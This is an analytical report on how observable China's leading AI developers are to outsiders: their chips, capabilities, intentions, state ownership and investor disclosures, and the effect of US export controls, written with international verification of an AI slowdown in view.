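# Chinese AI companies between private business and state program: what outsiders can observe

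## What outsiders can see of a private AI company, a state program and the Chinese firms in between

China's best-known developers of artificial intelligence (AI), among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, are businesses with founders, investors and paying customers, and they compete hard with one another. They also work under the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads), which can direct a company, finance it and draw on its technology for the armed forces. Analysts outside China disagree about whether to treat these firms as companies, state programs or something else, in large part because outsiders can check so little.

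What outsiders can observe matters most to a rival considering slowing down. Suppose the US government agreed to hold back the most powerful AI models if China did the same. If Chinese developers carried on in secret, the Americans would give up their lead. If Chinese developers complied but Washington could not tell, fear of cheating would probably restart the race anyway. Chinese officials face the same problem with American developers. Governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement, but only if each can check whether the other is complying.

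### Four questions about a developer

Observability is how much an outsider can reliably learn about a developer and its conduct. A firm can be easy to observe in one respect and hard to observe in another, so it makes sense to ask separately about its computing power, the capability of its models, its intentions, and who can give it orders.

Computing power limits what a developer can attempt, since training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. These chips leave traces because they have to be manufactured and sold, and the buildings that house them use a great deal of electricity. The traces can mislead, though, because the company that owns the chips may not be the one using them. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data project from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies,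 while much of what Google owns is not used by its own AI lab.

Capability is easier to judge, at least for models that the developer has released. Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, and when a developer publishes open weights (a model's learned parameters, free to download and run), outsiders can test the model directly. When some commentators dismissed DeepSeek's R1 model as propaganda in January 2025, American university researchers reproduced part of the results, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But a released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. The developer may have a better model it hasn't released, which is the one a worried rival would want to know about.

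Intentions are even harder to observe. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said in interviews that the company exists to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. That is some evidence of a long-term aim, but very little evidence of whether DeepSeek would start a particular training run next spring, or drop one if asked. Plans can also change in a week, while a data centre takes months or years to build.

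The last question is who can give the developer orders. Formally, the shareholders and the board can, but in practice a government may be able to overrule both. That power could make a slowdown harder or easier, since a party-state strong enough to order its companies to race could also order them to stop. A promise of restraint from Beijing would be worth more if the companies had to obey it.

### How outsiders learn about companies and about secret programs

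Most of what the public knows about a private company comes from people with a commercial reason to share it. A company with publicly traded shares must issue regular audited reports, and managers who mislead shareholders risk lawsuits and penalties. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the reporting rules. Investors in an unlisted company see some of its accounts and occasionally pass them to reporters. Suppliers report their sales. Customers use the product and complain about it, and employees publish papers, change jobs and talk about the company.

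Suppliers can be especially useful sources when a company discloses little. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, interim chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told investors in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. This gives outsiders a total for one channel of Chinese chip buying without any disclosure from a Chinese company, but it does not show who holds the chips or what they run on them.

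A state program is an AI effort that a government owns, funds and directs, and whose details it can keep secret. Almost nobody involved has a reason to speak publicly, because the program has no shareholders, may have no customers, and staff who talk can go to prison. Foreign governments rely on intelligence services, satellite images, defectors and procurement notices that officials failed to hide. These methods work fairly well for detecting large physical objects, such as a new building with an unusual power supply, but badly for learning what the people inside have achieved.

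The Soviet biological weapons program shows how badly. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments grasped its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A commercial front, in other words, is no proof of a commercial purpose. (The comparison has limits. Biopreparat did not sell its main product to the public or invite foreigners to inspect it, and Chinese AI developers do both.)

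American AI developers have never practiced full disclosure, so measuring Chinese firms against an American standard of it would be a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while unlisted, with no duty to send the SEC the reports that listed companies file. Anthropic made a public filing for a share offering only in 2026. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates this from electrical capacity and spending, publishing ranges and acknowledging some guesswork. When it launched its estimates in autumn 2026, they covered five American developers and no Chinese ones. Epoch AI says this is largely because it knows the American industry better, so the gap is weak evidence that Chinese firms are especially secretive.

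Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and Zhipu's and MiniMax's trade in Hong Kong, so all three companies must report regularly to investors. Alibaba's financial disclosure is therefore closer to Google's than to DeepSeek's.

Outsiders can learn about even DeepSeek's funding through leaks and public records, as they can with other companies. DeepSeek had published no details of the second funding round it held in 2026, but reporters obtained them for The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) later drew on newly updated company registration records, which name the state telecommunications operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the backers of the vehicle that DeepSeek used for the round. A state weapons laboratory does not normally file a list of its investors, although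 some of the investors on DeepSeek's list belong to the state.

### The five developers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, which had already bought more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips for its own trading research. DeepSeek's 2026 funding round raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), with 27 per cent from state investors according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The company's value reached $86 billion, according to Kommersant's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026), which cites Singapore's Straits Times.

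Yang Zhilin and colleagues started Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. The company makes the Kimi models and publishes the weights of its main releases. In late 2026, its models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Venture funds and larger technology companies, including Alibaba, have financed it.

Alibaba, an e-commerce group founded in 1999, is by far the oldest of the five. It also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and develops the Qwen family of models, so it sells computing power to other developers while competing with them. In 2026, the US government approved Alibaba and nine other Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

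Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it controlled American technology. Zhipu still went public in Hong Kong a year later.

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that Yan Junjie co-founded in 2021. It makes text, speech and video models and earns much of its revenue from consumer apps abroad. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, within days of Zhipu's.

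On its face, none of the five fits the definition of a state program, since private founders or shareholders started them and they sell to the public. But the state can still constrain them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces a cycle in which China's leaders loosen their hold on technology companies when the country seems to be falling behind and tighten it when they feel strong. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and state bodies took board seats at some technology companies. Then ChatGPT appeared, the economy weakened, and in 2023 regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI after academics objected and companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied. The companies evidently have interests separate from the state's and some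 room to press them, though the state decides how much.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and research available to its armed forces, and vice versa. American officials cite it as a main reason for restricting chip sales, because chips that a civilian developer buys may end up serving the Chinese military. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian bodies and that American officials have had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Military-civil fusion is a reason to look for military work at a given firm, but it does not by itself establish that the firm does any.

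### Counting chips

Developers use many kinds of chip, and a bare count of them means little. Analysts usually convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (8-bit being a low numerical precision that suits AI work), divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

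H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for chips that cannot work at 8 bits. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. This omission matters a lot for Chinese buyers, because American export rules pushed Nvidia to design chips for them that were weak on one measure and strong on another.

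### American chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, first restricted the sale of leading AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the links between chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. The officials behind it expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and thought any new chip tailored to the rule would take years to develop.

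Officials had overlooked the tiny electrical fuses that Nvidia builds into each chip so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. CSIS found that Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its links without reducing its processing power, which made a chip it could legally sell, the A800. Nvidia also lightly re-engineered the H100 to make the H800, which still counts as a full H100e by processing power. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes chips that few people use for AI.

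The October 2023 rule stopped relying on interconnect speed. BIS instead used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit-length of the numbers it handles, and performance density, which relates TPP to the chip's area. Exporting the A800 and H800 to China now required a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with fast memory. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, but it is better at running trained models than that number suggests.

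In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for the H20. By August it had approved sales on condition that it received 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese authorities then raised security concerns about the chip. The Trump administration had meanwhile abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced.

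A larger opening came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China with case-by-case review. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Sellers must have an independent American laboratory test the shipments, limit total sales to China and Macau to half of what they ship to American users, and name the remote users who would have access from China and several other countries.

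This time the Chinese government held up the trade by restricting imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology. In November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips (600,000 H100e) were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. On November 17 Kress said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume.

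A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia, and the rules on physical exports did not clearly prohibit this. BIS (2026) had confirmed in guidance of May 31 that the licence requirement follows a company's headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad needs a licence to receive advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), an interim final rule issued on November 19 and effective immediately, also covers remote access. It requires exporters to have a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

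The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster for a leading developer. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which gives companies such as Alibaba some leeway. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports a further licence requirement for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be sent on to other countries.

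The rule may also change what the US government can see. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Until now, officials had no routine way of learning who rented what. If operators comply, Washington will gain a partial list of the Chinese developers that train models abroad and the capacity they use. Little of this information is likely to reach researchers outside government, because American law generally keeps export licence applications confidential.

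## What Chinese AI companies must disclose to investors

Anyone can read what a company files with a stock exchange, whereas export licence files are not public. Of the five developers, Alibaba must publish the most, because its shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, come next. They must publish audited annual accounts, half-year accounts and prompt news of important events. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no listed shares and don't have to publish accounts, although both reportedly plan to list.

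A company high in this order may still disclose little about AI. Alibaba's models are a small part of a huge shopping group, which includes their costs in its totals without listing them separately. Zhipu and MiniMax do little except build and sell models, so an outsider can learn more about AI from their much shorter accounts.

### Alibaba's annual report

Foreign companies listed in New York file an annual report with the SEC on Form 20-F, which must contain audited accounts, a description of the business and the main risks to investors. Unlike American companies, they do not have to file quarterly reports, though Alibaba publishes quarterly results anyway. For the year to March 31, 2026, Alibaba (2026) reported revenue of 1.02 trillion yuan ($148 billion). Its operating profit fell from 141 billion yuan to 50 billion.

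In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Outsiders can roughly check this spending against its balance sheet. The book value of its property, equipment and intangible assets rose by about 75 billion yuan ($10.9 billion) over the fiscal year, from 224 billion yuan to 300 billion. Alibaba probably spent considerably more than that, because depreciation lowers book value every year. But the total includes warehouses and offices, and even a data centre's cost covers land, power equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Outsiders can therefore tell that Alibaba is building on a large scale, but they can't work out the number of chips from these figures.

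Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 40 per cent in the quarter to March 2026, and AI-related products made up 30 per cent of that revenue. The company offers computing in 34 regions worldwide, each a group of data centres serving one area, and its chip subsidiary, T-Head, now makes AI chips "at scale". Alibaba's descriptions of the cloud business, T-Head and the data centres omit the number of chips, the locations of clusters and the split of computing power between Qwen and paying customers.

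For a government worried about a secret training run, the missing division of chips between customers and in-house models is probably the most serious of these gaps. Alibaba could move a large block of chips from customers to Qwen, and the only public sign might be a dip in cloud revenue, which investors could easily blame on weak demand.

Alibaba also warns investors that the Chinese government "may intervene in or influence our operations". This warning is mostly a legal precaution. In 2021 the SEC's staff told companies based in China to describe such risks prominently, and lawyers draft the warnings to cover anything that might happen. The warnings are evidence that the government has the power to intervene, but very little evidence of how often it does.

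Alibaba tells investors that the Chinese authorities publish some policies and internal rules late or never, and may apply them retroactively, so the company may not know it has broken a rule until afterwards. If Alibaba doesn't know all the rules it is under, outsiders can hardly conclude that no government order exists just because its annual report doesn't mention one.

The company that reports to investors is also legally separate from the businesses it reports on. The Alibaba shares that trade in New York are shares in a Cayman Islands holding company. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so mainland companies hold certain licences. Alibaba's managers and partners own these companies on paper, but the group controls them by contract. According to Alibaba, no court has tested those contracts. Most of its revenue, however, comes through subsidiaries that it owns. The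 SEC can make demands of the Cayman parent, but most of the staff and records are in mainland China. China's Securities Law bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence there directly, and bars anyone from sending securities records abroad without official consent.

### The dispute over audit inspections

The same restrictions led to a long dispute over audit inspections. American law requires a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the firms that audit companies with shares on American exchanges. Its inspectors read the working papers from selected audits to see whether the auditors properly checked the figures. For years Chinese authorities refused to allow this on American terms, partly because, they said, the papers might contain state secrets.

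The issue became urgent in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act requires the SEC to list companies whose auditors the PCAOB cannot fully inspect, and to ban trading in the shares of any company that stays on the list for two years in a row. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it. Companies on the list must also certify that no foreign government owns or controls them.

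In December 2021 the PCAOB found that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, and in August 2022 the SEC put Alibaba on its list of companies at risk of delisting. Later that month the PCAOB reached an agreement with Chinese regulators, and by December 15 it had announced complete access and withdrawn its earlier finding. The SEC has not put Alibaba back on the list since, and Alibaba does not expect to be added after it files its 2026 report. The threat of delisting is therefore dormant, but it would return if the PCAOB went two years without access.

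Since 2023 the PCAOB has used its access to publish inspection reports on Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms. The reports describe audits that rested on too little evidence, and the PCAOB has penalised several firms. The inspections make it more likely that Alibaba owns the servers on its balance sheet and paid what it says it paid for them. However, neither the auditors nor the inspectors ask what the servers trained, and American law keeps the working papers that inspectors collect confidential.

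### The first accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu's 2025 figures come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it filed under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The dollar conversions assume 7.2 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax reports in dollars, and its 2025 losses and research spending come from the Chinese website Taibo. Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026) reports that MiniMax had revenue of $30.5 million in 2024. Its revenue grew by about 159 per cent in 2025.

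| 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan ($101 million) | about $79 million |
| Reported loss | 4.72 billion yuan ($655 million) | $1.87 billion |
| Adjusted loss | 3.18 billion yuan ($442 million) | $251 million |
| Research and development | 3.18 billion yuan ($442 million) | $253 million |

About $1.59 billion of MiniMax's reported loss was a non-cash charge. Accounting rules treated its early investors' special shares as a debt, which grew on paper as the company became more valuable. The adjusted loss excludes this charge and is a better guide to what the business costs to run.

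Zhipu spent more than four yuan on research for every yuan of revenue, and MiniMax spent more than three dollars for every dollar. Such spending is normal for a start-up that hopes to dominate a new market, but it would also fit a company whose backers cared more about national strength than about profit. Readers can't tell from an income statement which kind of company they are looking at.

MiniMax's customers are mainly app subscribers abroad, so foreigners can roughly track how popular its products are. Zhipu sells mainly to organisations, and 74 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, where outsiders cannot see what the models do. One customer provided 19 per cent of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, but none provided more than 10 per cent in 2025. The international accounting standard requires a company to report a customer's share of revenue once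 it reaches 10 per cent, but not to name the customer. A state body could therefore have bought up to 72 million yuan of services from Zhipu in 2025 without appearing separately in the accounts.

Both companies have to describe the risks they face. One of Zhipu's is its place on the Entity List, which has limited its access to some American technology and suppliers, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*. Zhipu, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, does not name the Entity List among the principal risks in its annual results. It includes its reliance on outside suppliers of computing power and refers readers to the prospectus for further details. The company acknowledges that demand had exceeded its computing power since February 2026. It also claims that its models run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones, but it does not identify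 the chips or give a measurement, so the claim deserves little weight until someone can test it.

### From a computing bill to a number of chips

Neither company has to publish a chip count, but a computing bill can stand in for one. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, of which 1.15 billion yuan (about $160 million) went on computing services, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). An average number of rented chips follows from a simple division:

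Average number of chips = computing fees ÷ (hours in the period × price per chip-hour)

Zhipu paid about $36,800 for each of the half-year's 4,344 hours. At $2 an hour for an H100-class chip, a fairly ordinary price on the American market in 2025, Zhipu could have rented about 18,400 chips running continuously for that money. At $3 an hour it could have rented about 12,300, and at $1.50 about 24,500. Even the lowest of these figures is about 16 times the 760 H100s at which the new American rule on remote access begins to apply.

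The price and the type of chip are both assumptions. If Zhipu rented weaker chips at $1 an hour, it could have had almost 37,000 of them and still less total computing power than 18,400 H100s would provide. The fees may also cover storage, networking and technical support, in which case all these figures are too high. But the figures leave out equipment that Zhipu leased and counted as its own, and the computing it used to serve customers, which appears elsewhere in the accounts. A range of 12,000 to 25,000 chips is a reasonable estimate for Zhipu's rented research computing, but I would not put much weight on the middle of the range.

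Zhipu's annual results show that its capital expenditure fell by 84 per cent in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million. The company had mostly stopped leasing equipment, which counts as capital expenditure, and started buying computing as a service, which does not, so capital expenditure alone is a poor guide to its spending on computing. The commentary on research spending cites higher computing fees as a cause of growth but gives no amount for them. Research spending was about 1.6 billion yuan in each half of the year, so Zhipu's rented research computing probably did not grow much between the two halves, unless prices fell.

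The best figure for MiniMax covers only one supplier, Alibaba's cloud business. MiniMax's payments to it rose from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*, which summarises the prospectus. At $2 per chip per hour, the 2025 sum would rent about 4,500 chips running continuously for those nine months. Hong Kong requires companies to describe their dealings with large shareholders, and Alibaba is one of MiniMax's large shareholders. MiniMax might not have reported payments of the same size to an unrelated cloud company separately.

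Listed companies also have to explain how they will use the money they raise, which is some evidence of their plans. When Zhipu sold new shares in July 2026, it set aside 55 per cent of the proceeds for research and development, including bulk purchases of servers and a computing cluster of its own, according to *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, a contributed article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Zhipu expects to spend all the money by the end of 2027. If it does, outsiders will be able to tell more about its computing power from its capital expenditure than they can now, and less from its rental bill.

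### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's plans to list

DeepSeek appears to be preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, though the reports all rely on unnamed sources. Press reports in July 2026 said it would prepare accounts by the end of December and apply around the turn of the year. In September, Reuters reported that it had hired CITIC Securities, a large Chinese investment bank, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). CITIC had begun to examine the company's books by then, but the two had not signed a formal agreement for pre-listing "tutoring", according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported on October 22 that DeepSeek might list early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential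 Shanghai IPO* (2026).

In tutoring, the bank coaches a company's managers in securities law and registers the process with the local office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which makes the registration public. Tutoring would probably be DeepSeek's first official step towards a listing, well before any prospectus, but a listing may not follow. Caixin Global reports that Zhipu registered for tutoring in April 2025, heard nothing from the CSRC about its Shanghai proposal and went to Hong Kong instead. Zhipu has since returned to Shanghai with a plan to raise 15 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) describes similar preparations at MiniMax.

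On June 17, 2026, the Shanghai exchange issued a guideline for AI companies that develop large models and have yet to make a profit. According to 钛媒体's list of the main conditions, an applicant must have at least one model in large-scale use and must disclose its number of users, how often customers call its models, and how its models rank in downloads and on well-known tests. It must also either have made a technical breakthrough with a clear advantage over rivals or be leading a national AI project. The second option could reveal some companies' ties to the state. None of the listed conditions concerns chips or training runs.

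A Shanghai prospectus prepared under the ordinary rules might reveal more. It must include three years of audited accounts, the five largest customers and suppliers in each year, and dealings with related companies. DeepSeek would have to disclose its transactions with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and perhaps name whoever sells or rents it computing power there. The exchange also questions applicants in writing and publishes the questions and replies. Investors in New York or Hong Kong rarely see these in such detail before a listing.

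Moonshot is reportedly reorganising itself for a Hong Kong listing, with no firm date, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by the data company WireScreen. Like many Chinese start-ups, it has an offshore holding company above its operating company, which files nothing in China at the holding level. A Hong Kong prospectus would make the group's finances public for the first time, including its losses and main costs. Since May 2025, the Hong Kong exchange has let specialist technology companies apply confidentially, so Moonshot could apply months before outsiders heard of it.

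### What companies may withhold

Chinese law gives companies several grounds for withholding information. Rules issued by the CSRC and three other agencies in February 2023 require a company listing abroad to get official approval before it gives banks, auditors or foreign regulators any document that contains state secrets or the internal "work secrets" of government bodies. Working papers that auditors produce in mainland China must stay there unless the authorities approve their export. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission.

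These categories are broad, and officials decide what falls within them. A contract with a ministry could qualify, as could details of a data centre that serves one. The rules apply to Hong Kong as well as New York because Chinese law treats both as overseas markets.

Companies listed in Shanghai may withhold state secrets, and may also withhold or delay disclosing commercial secrets whose release would badly harm them. Suppliers to the Chinese armed forces have used such exemptions for years, listing there with code letters in place of their customers' names. Readers can see that a coded name hides something, but an omission on commercial grounds may be much harder to notice. A developer that owned American chips it was not supposed to have would have an obvious reason not to disclose them, since naming the seller in a prospectus could lead American investigators to it.

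Secrecy law probably matters less day to day than what investors ask for. They want to know whether a company will make money, and they don't ask for the information a rival government wants. Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed their spending on computing because it accounts for so much of their losses, and no securities regulator asked either company to describe its next training run.

### What American developers publish

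American securities law leaves much the same gap. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports its capital spending every quarter, but not how many AI chips it has. Anthropic is moving towards a share offering, which requires it to publish audited accounts and its material contracts. These should give investors a clearer idea of its computing commitments. Zhipu and MiniMax have published more financial information than Anthropic did for most of its history.

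A law about AI itself makes the larger difference. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell state officials about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Outsiders cannot learn about these risks from released models, and the public does not see the summaries. The act does not require developers to disclose a chip count either.

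The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it makes no exception for foreign companies. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether one of its closed Qwen models passes the computing test, because the calculation requires the model's size and the amount of training data.

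## Who owns and finances the companies

A developer's accounts show what it spends, but they are a poor guide to who financed it and what those backers can demand in return. Outsiders mostly learn this from share registers, which in China cover even companies that publish no accounts, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### The offshore parent and the mainland company

Chinese AI start-ups have typically had the same two layers as Moonshot, an offshore holding company and a mainland operating company. Foreign venture funds and the founders hold their shares in the offshore company. Because that company files nothing in China, outsiders rarely see who owns it unless it goes public. The mainland company holds the licences and employs the staff. Chinese law requires ordinary limited companies to register their shareholders, and the public can look them up in an official online database or on commercial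 sites such as Qichacha and Tianyancha. Some of these sites have restricted access from abroad in recent years, which is one reason foreign researchers pay for the data.

WireScreen traced the mainland shareholder registers of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun in August 2026, along with MiniMax's group register. Government bodies hold their shares in the mainland companies, while much of the venture money is offshore, so a state body with 10 per cent of an operating company may own much less than 10 per cent of the group. The mainland records leave much about ownership unclear, including the size of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot. Press estimates range from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, but the companies have confirmed none of them and WireScreen declines to pick one.

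The two-layer structure is becoming less common because Chinese regulators have pressed companies to give it up. StepFun dismantled its structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong as a mainland company. MiniMax keeps its offshore parent, but the parent is listed, so its main shareholders are publicly disclosed. DeepSeek took its 2026 investments through mainland partnerships, so its register shows more about its owners than Moonshot's does.

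### Following a stake back to its owners

A company's registered shareholders are often funds, which have investors of their own. Look-through ownership is a stake calculated by tracing each shareholder back through funds and partnerships to its final owners.

Take an invented start-up, Lantern AI. A venture fund holds 20 per cent of it. A provincial investment company supplied 30 per cent of the fund's money, so its look-through stake in Lantern is 20% × 30% = 6%. The province's finance bureau owns half of the investment company, so the bureau's stake is 6% × 50% = 3%. If the bureau also reached 1 per cent of Lantern through a different fund, an analyst would add the two routes together:

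Look-through stake = sum, over every route, of the percentages along that route multiplied together

The finance bureau does not appear on Lantern's register, but it stands to receive about 3 per cent of the profits. It has no vote in Lantern, because the managing partner runs a Chinese limited partnership even though the limited partners supply most of the money. The venture fund's manager therefore votes the fund's whole 20 per cent stake in Lantern, even if the manager put in almost nothing.

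### Moonshot's eighteen government owners

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 per cent, two investment partnerships hold 11.8 and 4.0 per cent, and Tencent holds a stake through an investment vehicle. The other nine are individuals and partnerships. None of the thirteen is a government body, so the company appears private from the shareholder register alone.

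WireScreen found more than thirty ultimate owners behind them, including eighteen government bodies, which together hold 18.1 per cent of the company. The National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages China's national pension reserve, holds 7.4 per cent. Shenzhen's finance bureau holds 2.7 per cent, the central government's commission for state-owned assets 1.3 per cent, the city of Yangzhou 1 per cent and Shanghai's state-assets commission 0.8 per cent. The other thirteen hold between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent each. Yang holds more than half the company, so government bodies own more than a third of the rest.

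WireScreen also found that state enterprises held 4.5 per cent, government guidance funds 3.6 per cent and state-linked insurers 1.8 per cent. It keeps these figures separate from the 18.1 per cent. Adding them all together could count the same money twice, because government bodies often own the guidance funds.

The pension fund accounts for two-fifths of the 18.1 per cent, but its stake is weak evidence of control. The fund exists to earn money for future pensions, and it invested in Moonshot through another investor's fund. That normally gives it no say in how that fund votes or what Moonshot trains. American public pension funds also invest in venture funds that back AI developers, and few people conclude that state governments run those developers. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese fund answers to the central government and has put money into funds with an explicit technology-policy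 purpose. These differences could explain why it was willing to back a company like Moonshot, but they would not give it a vote there.

Chinese start-ups also find it very hard to avoid state money. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang describes how foreign investors withdrew from Chinese venture capital as relations with the United States worsened, while new regulations reduced private Chinese investment. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to venture funds. A company that raised yuan from ordinary venture funds in those years probably ended up with several government bodies indirectly funding it, whether or not any official had taken an interest in its work.

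### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the main contributions: 20 billion yuan from founder Liang Wenfeng, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

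Investors in DeepSeek's funding round had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, could not sell for five years and received no votes, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up. Reuters was relaying a report by The Information and could not verify it.

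A company registration in July added two shareholders, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli and the national AI fund, which holds about 0.28 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The fund did therefore invest directly. The register does not cover private contracts, so it does not show the lock-up or the lack of voting rights.

The register can also be used to check the size of the round. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the fund paid about 980 million yuan. If that bought 0.28 per cent, the whole company was worth about 351 billion yuan, or roughly $52 billion, which fits the reported valuation of more than $50 billion. At the same price, Hangzhou Chengli's stake, about 8.5 per cent at the time, was worth 30 billion yuan. Adding the fund's payment gives 31 billion yuan of outside money, which matches the reported 51 billion minus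 Liang's 20 billion. The register cannot be used to check Liang's own contribution, because it does not separate the shares Liang bought in the round from those Liang already held.

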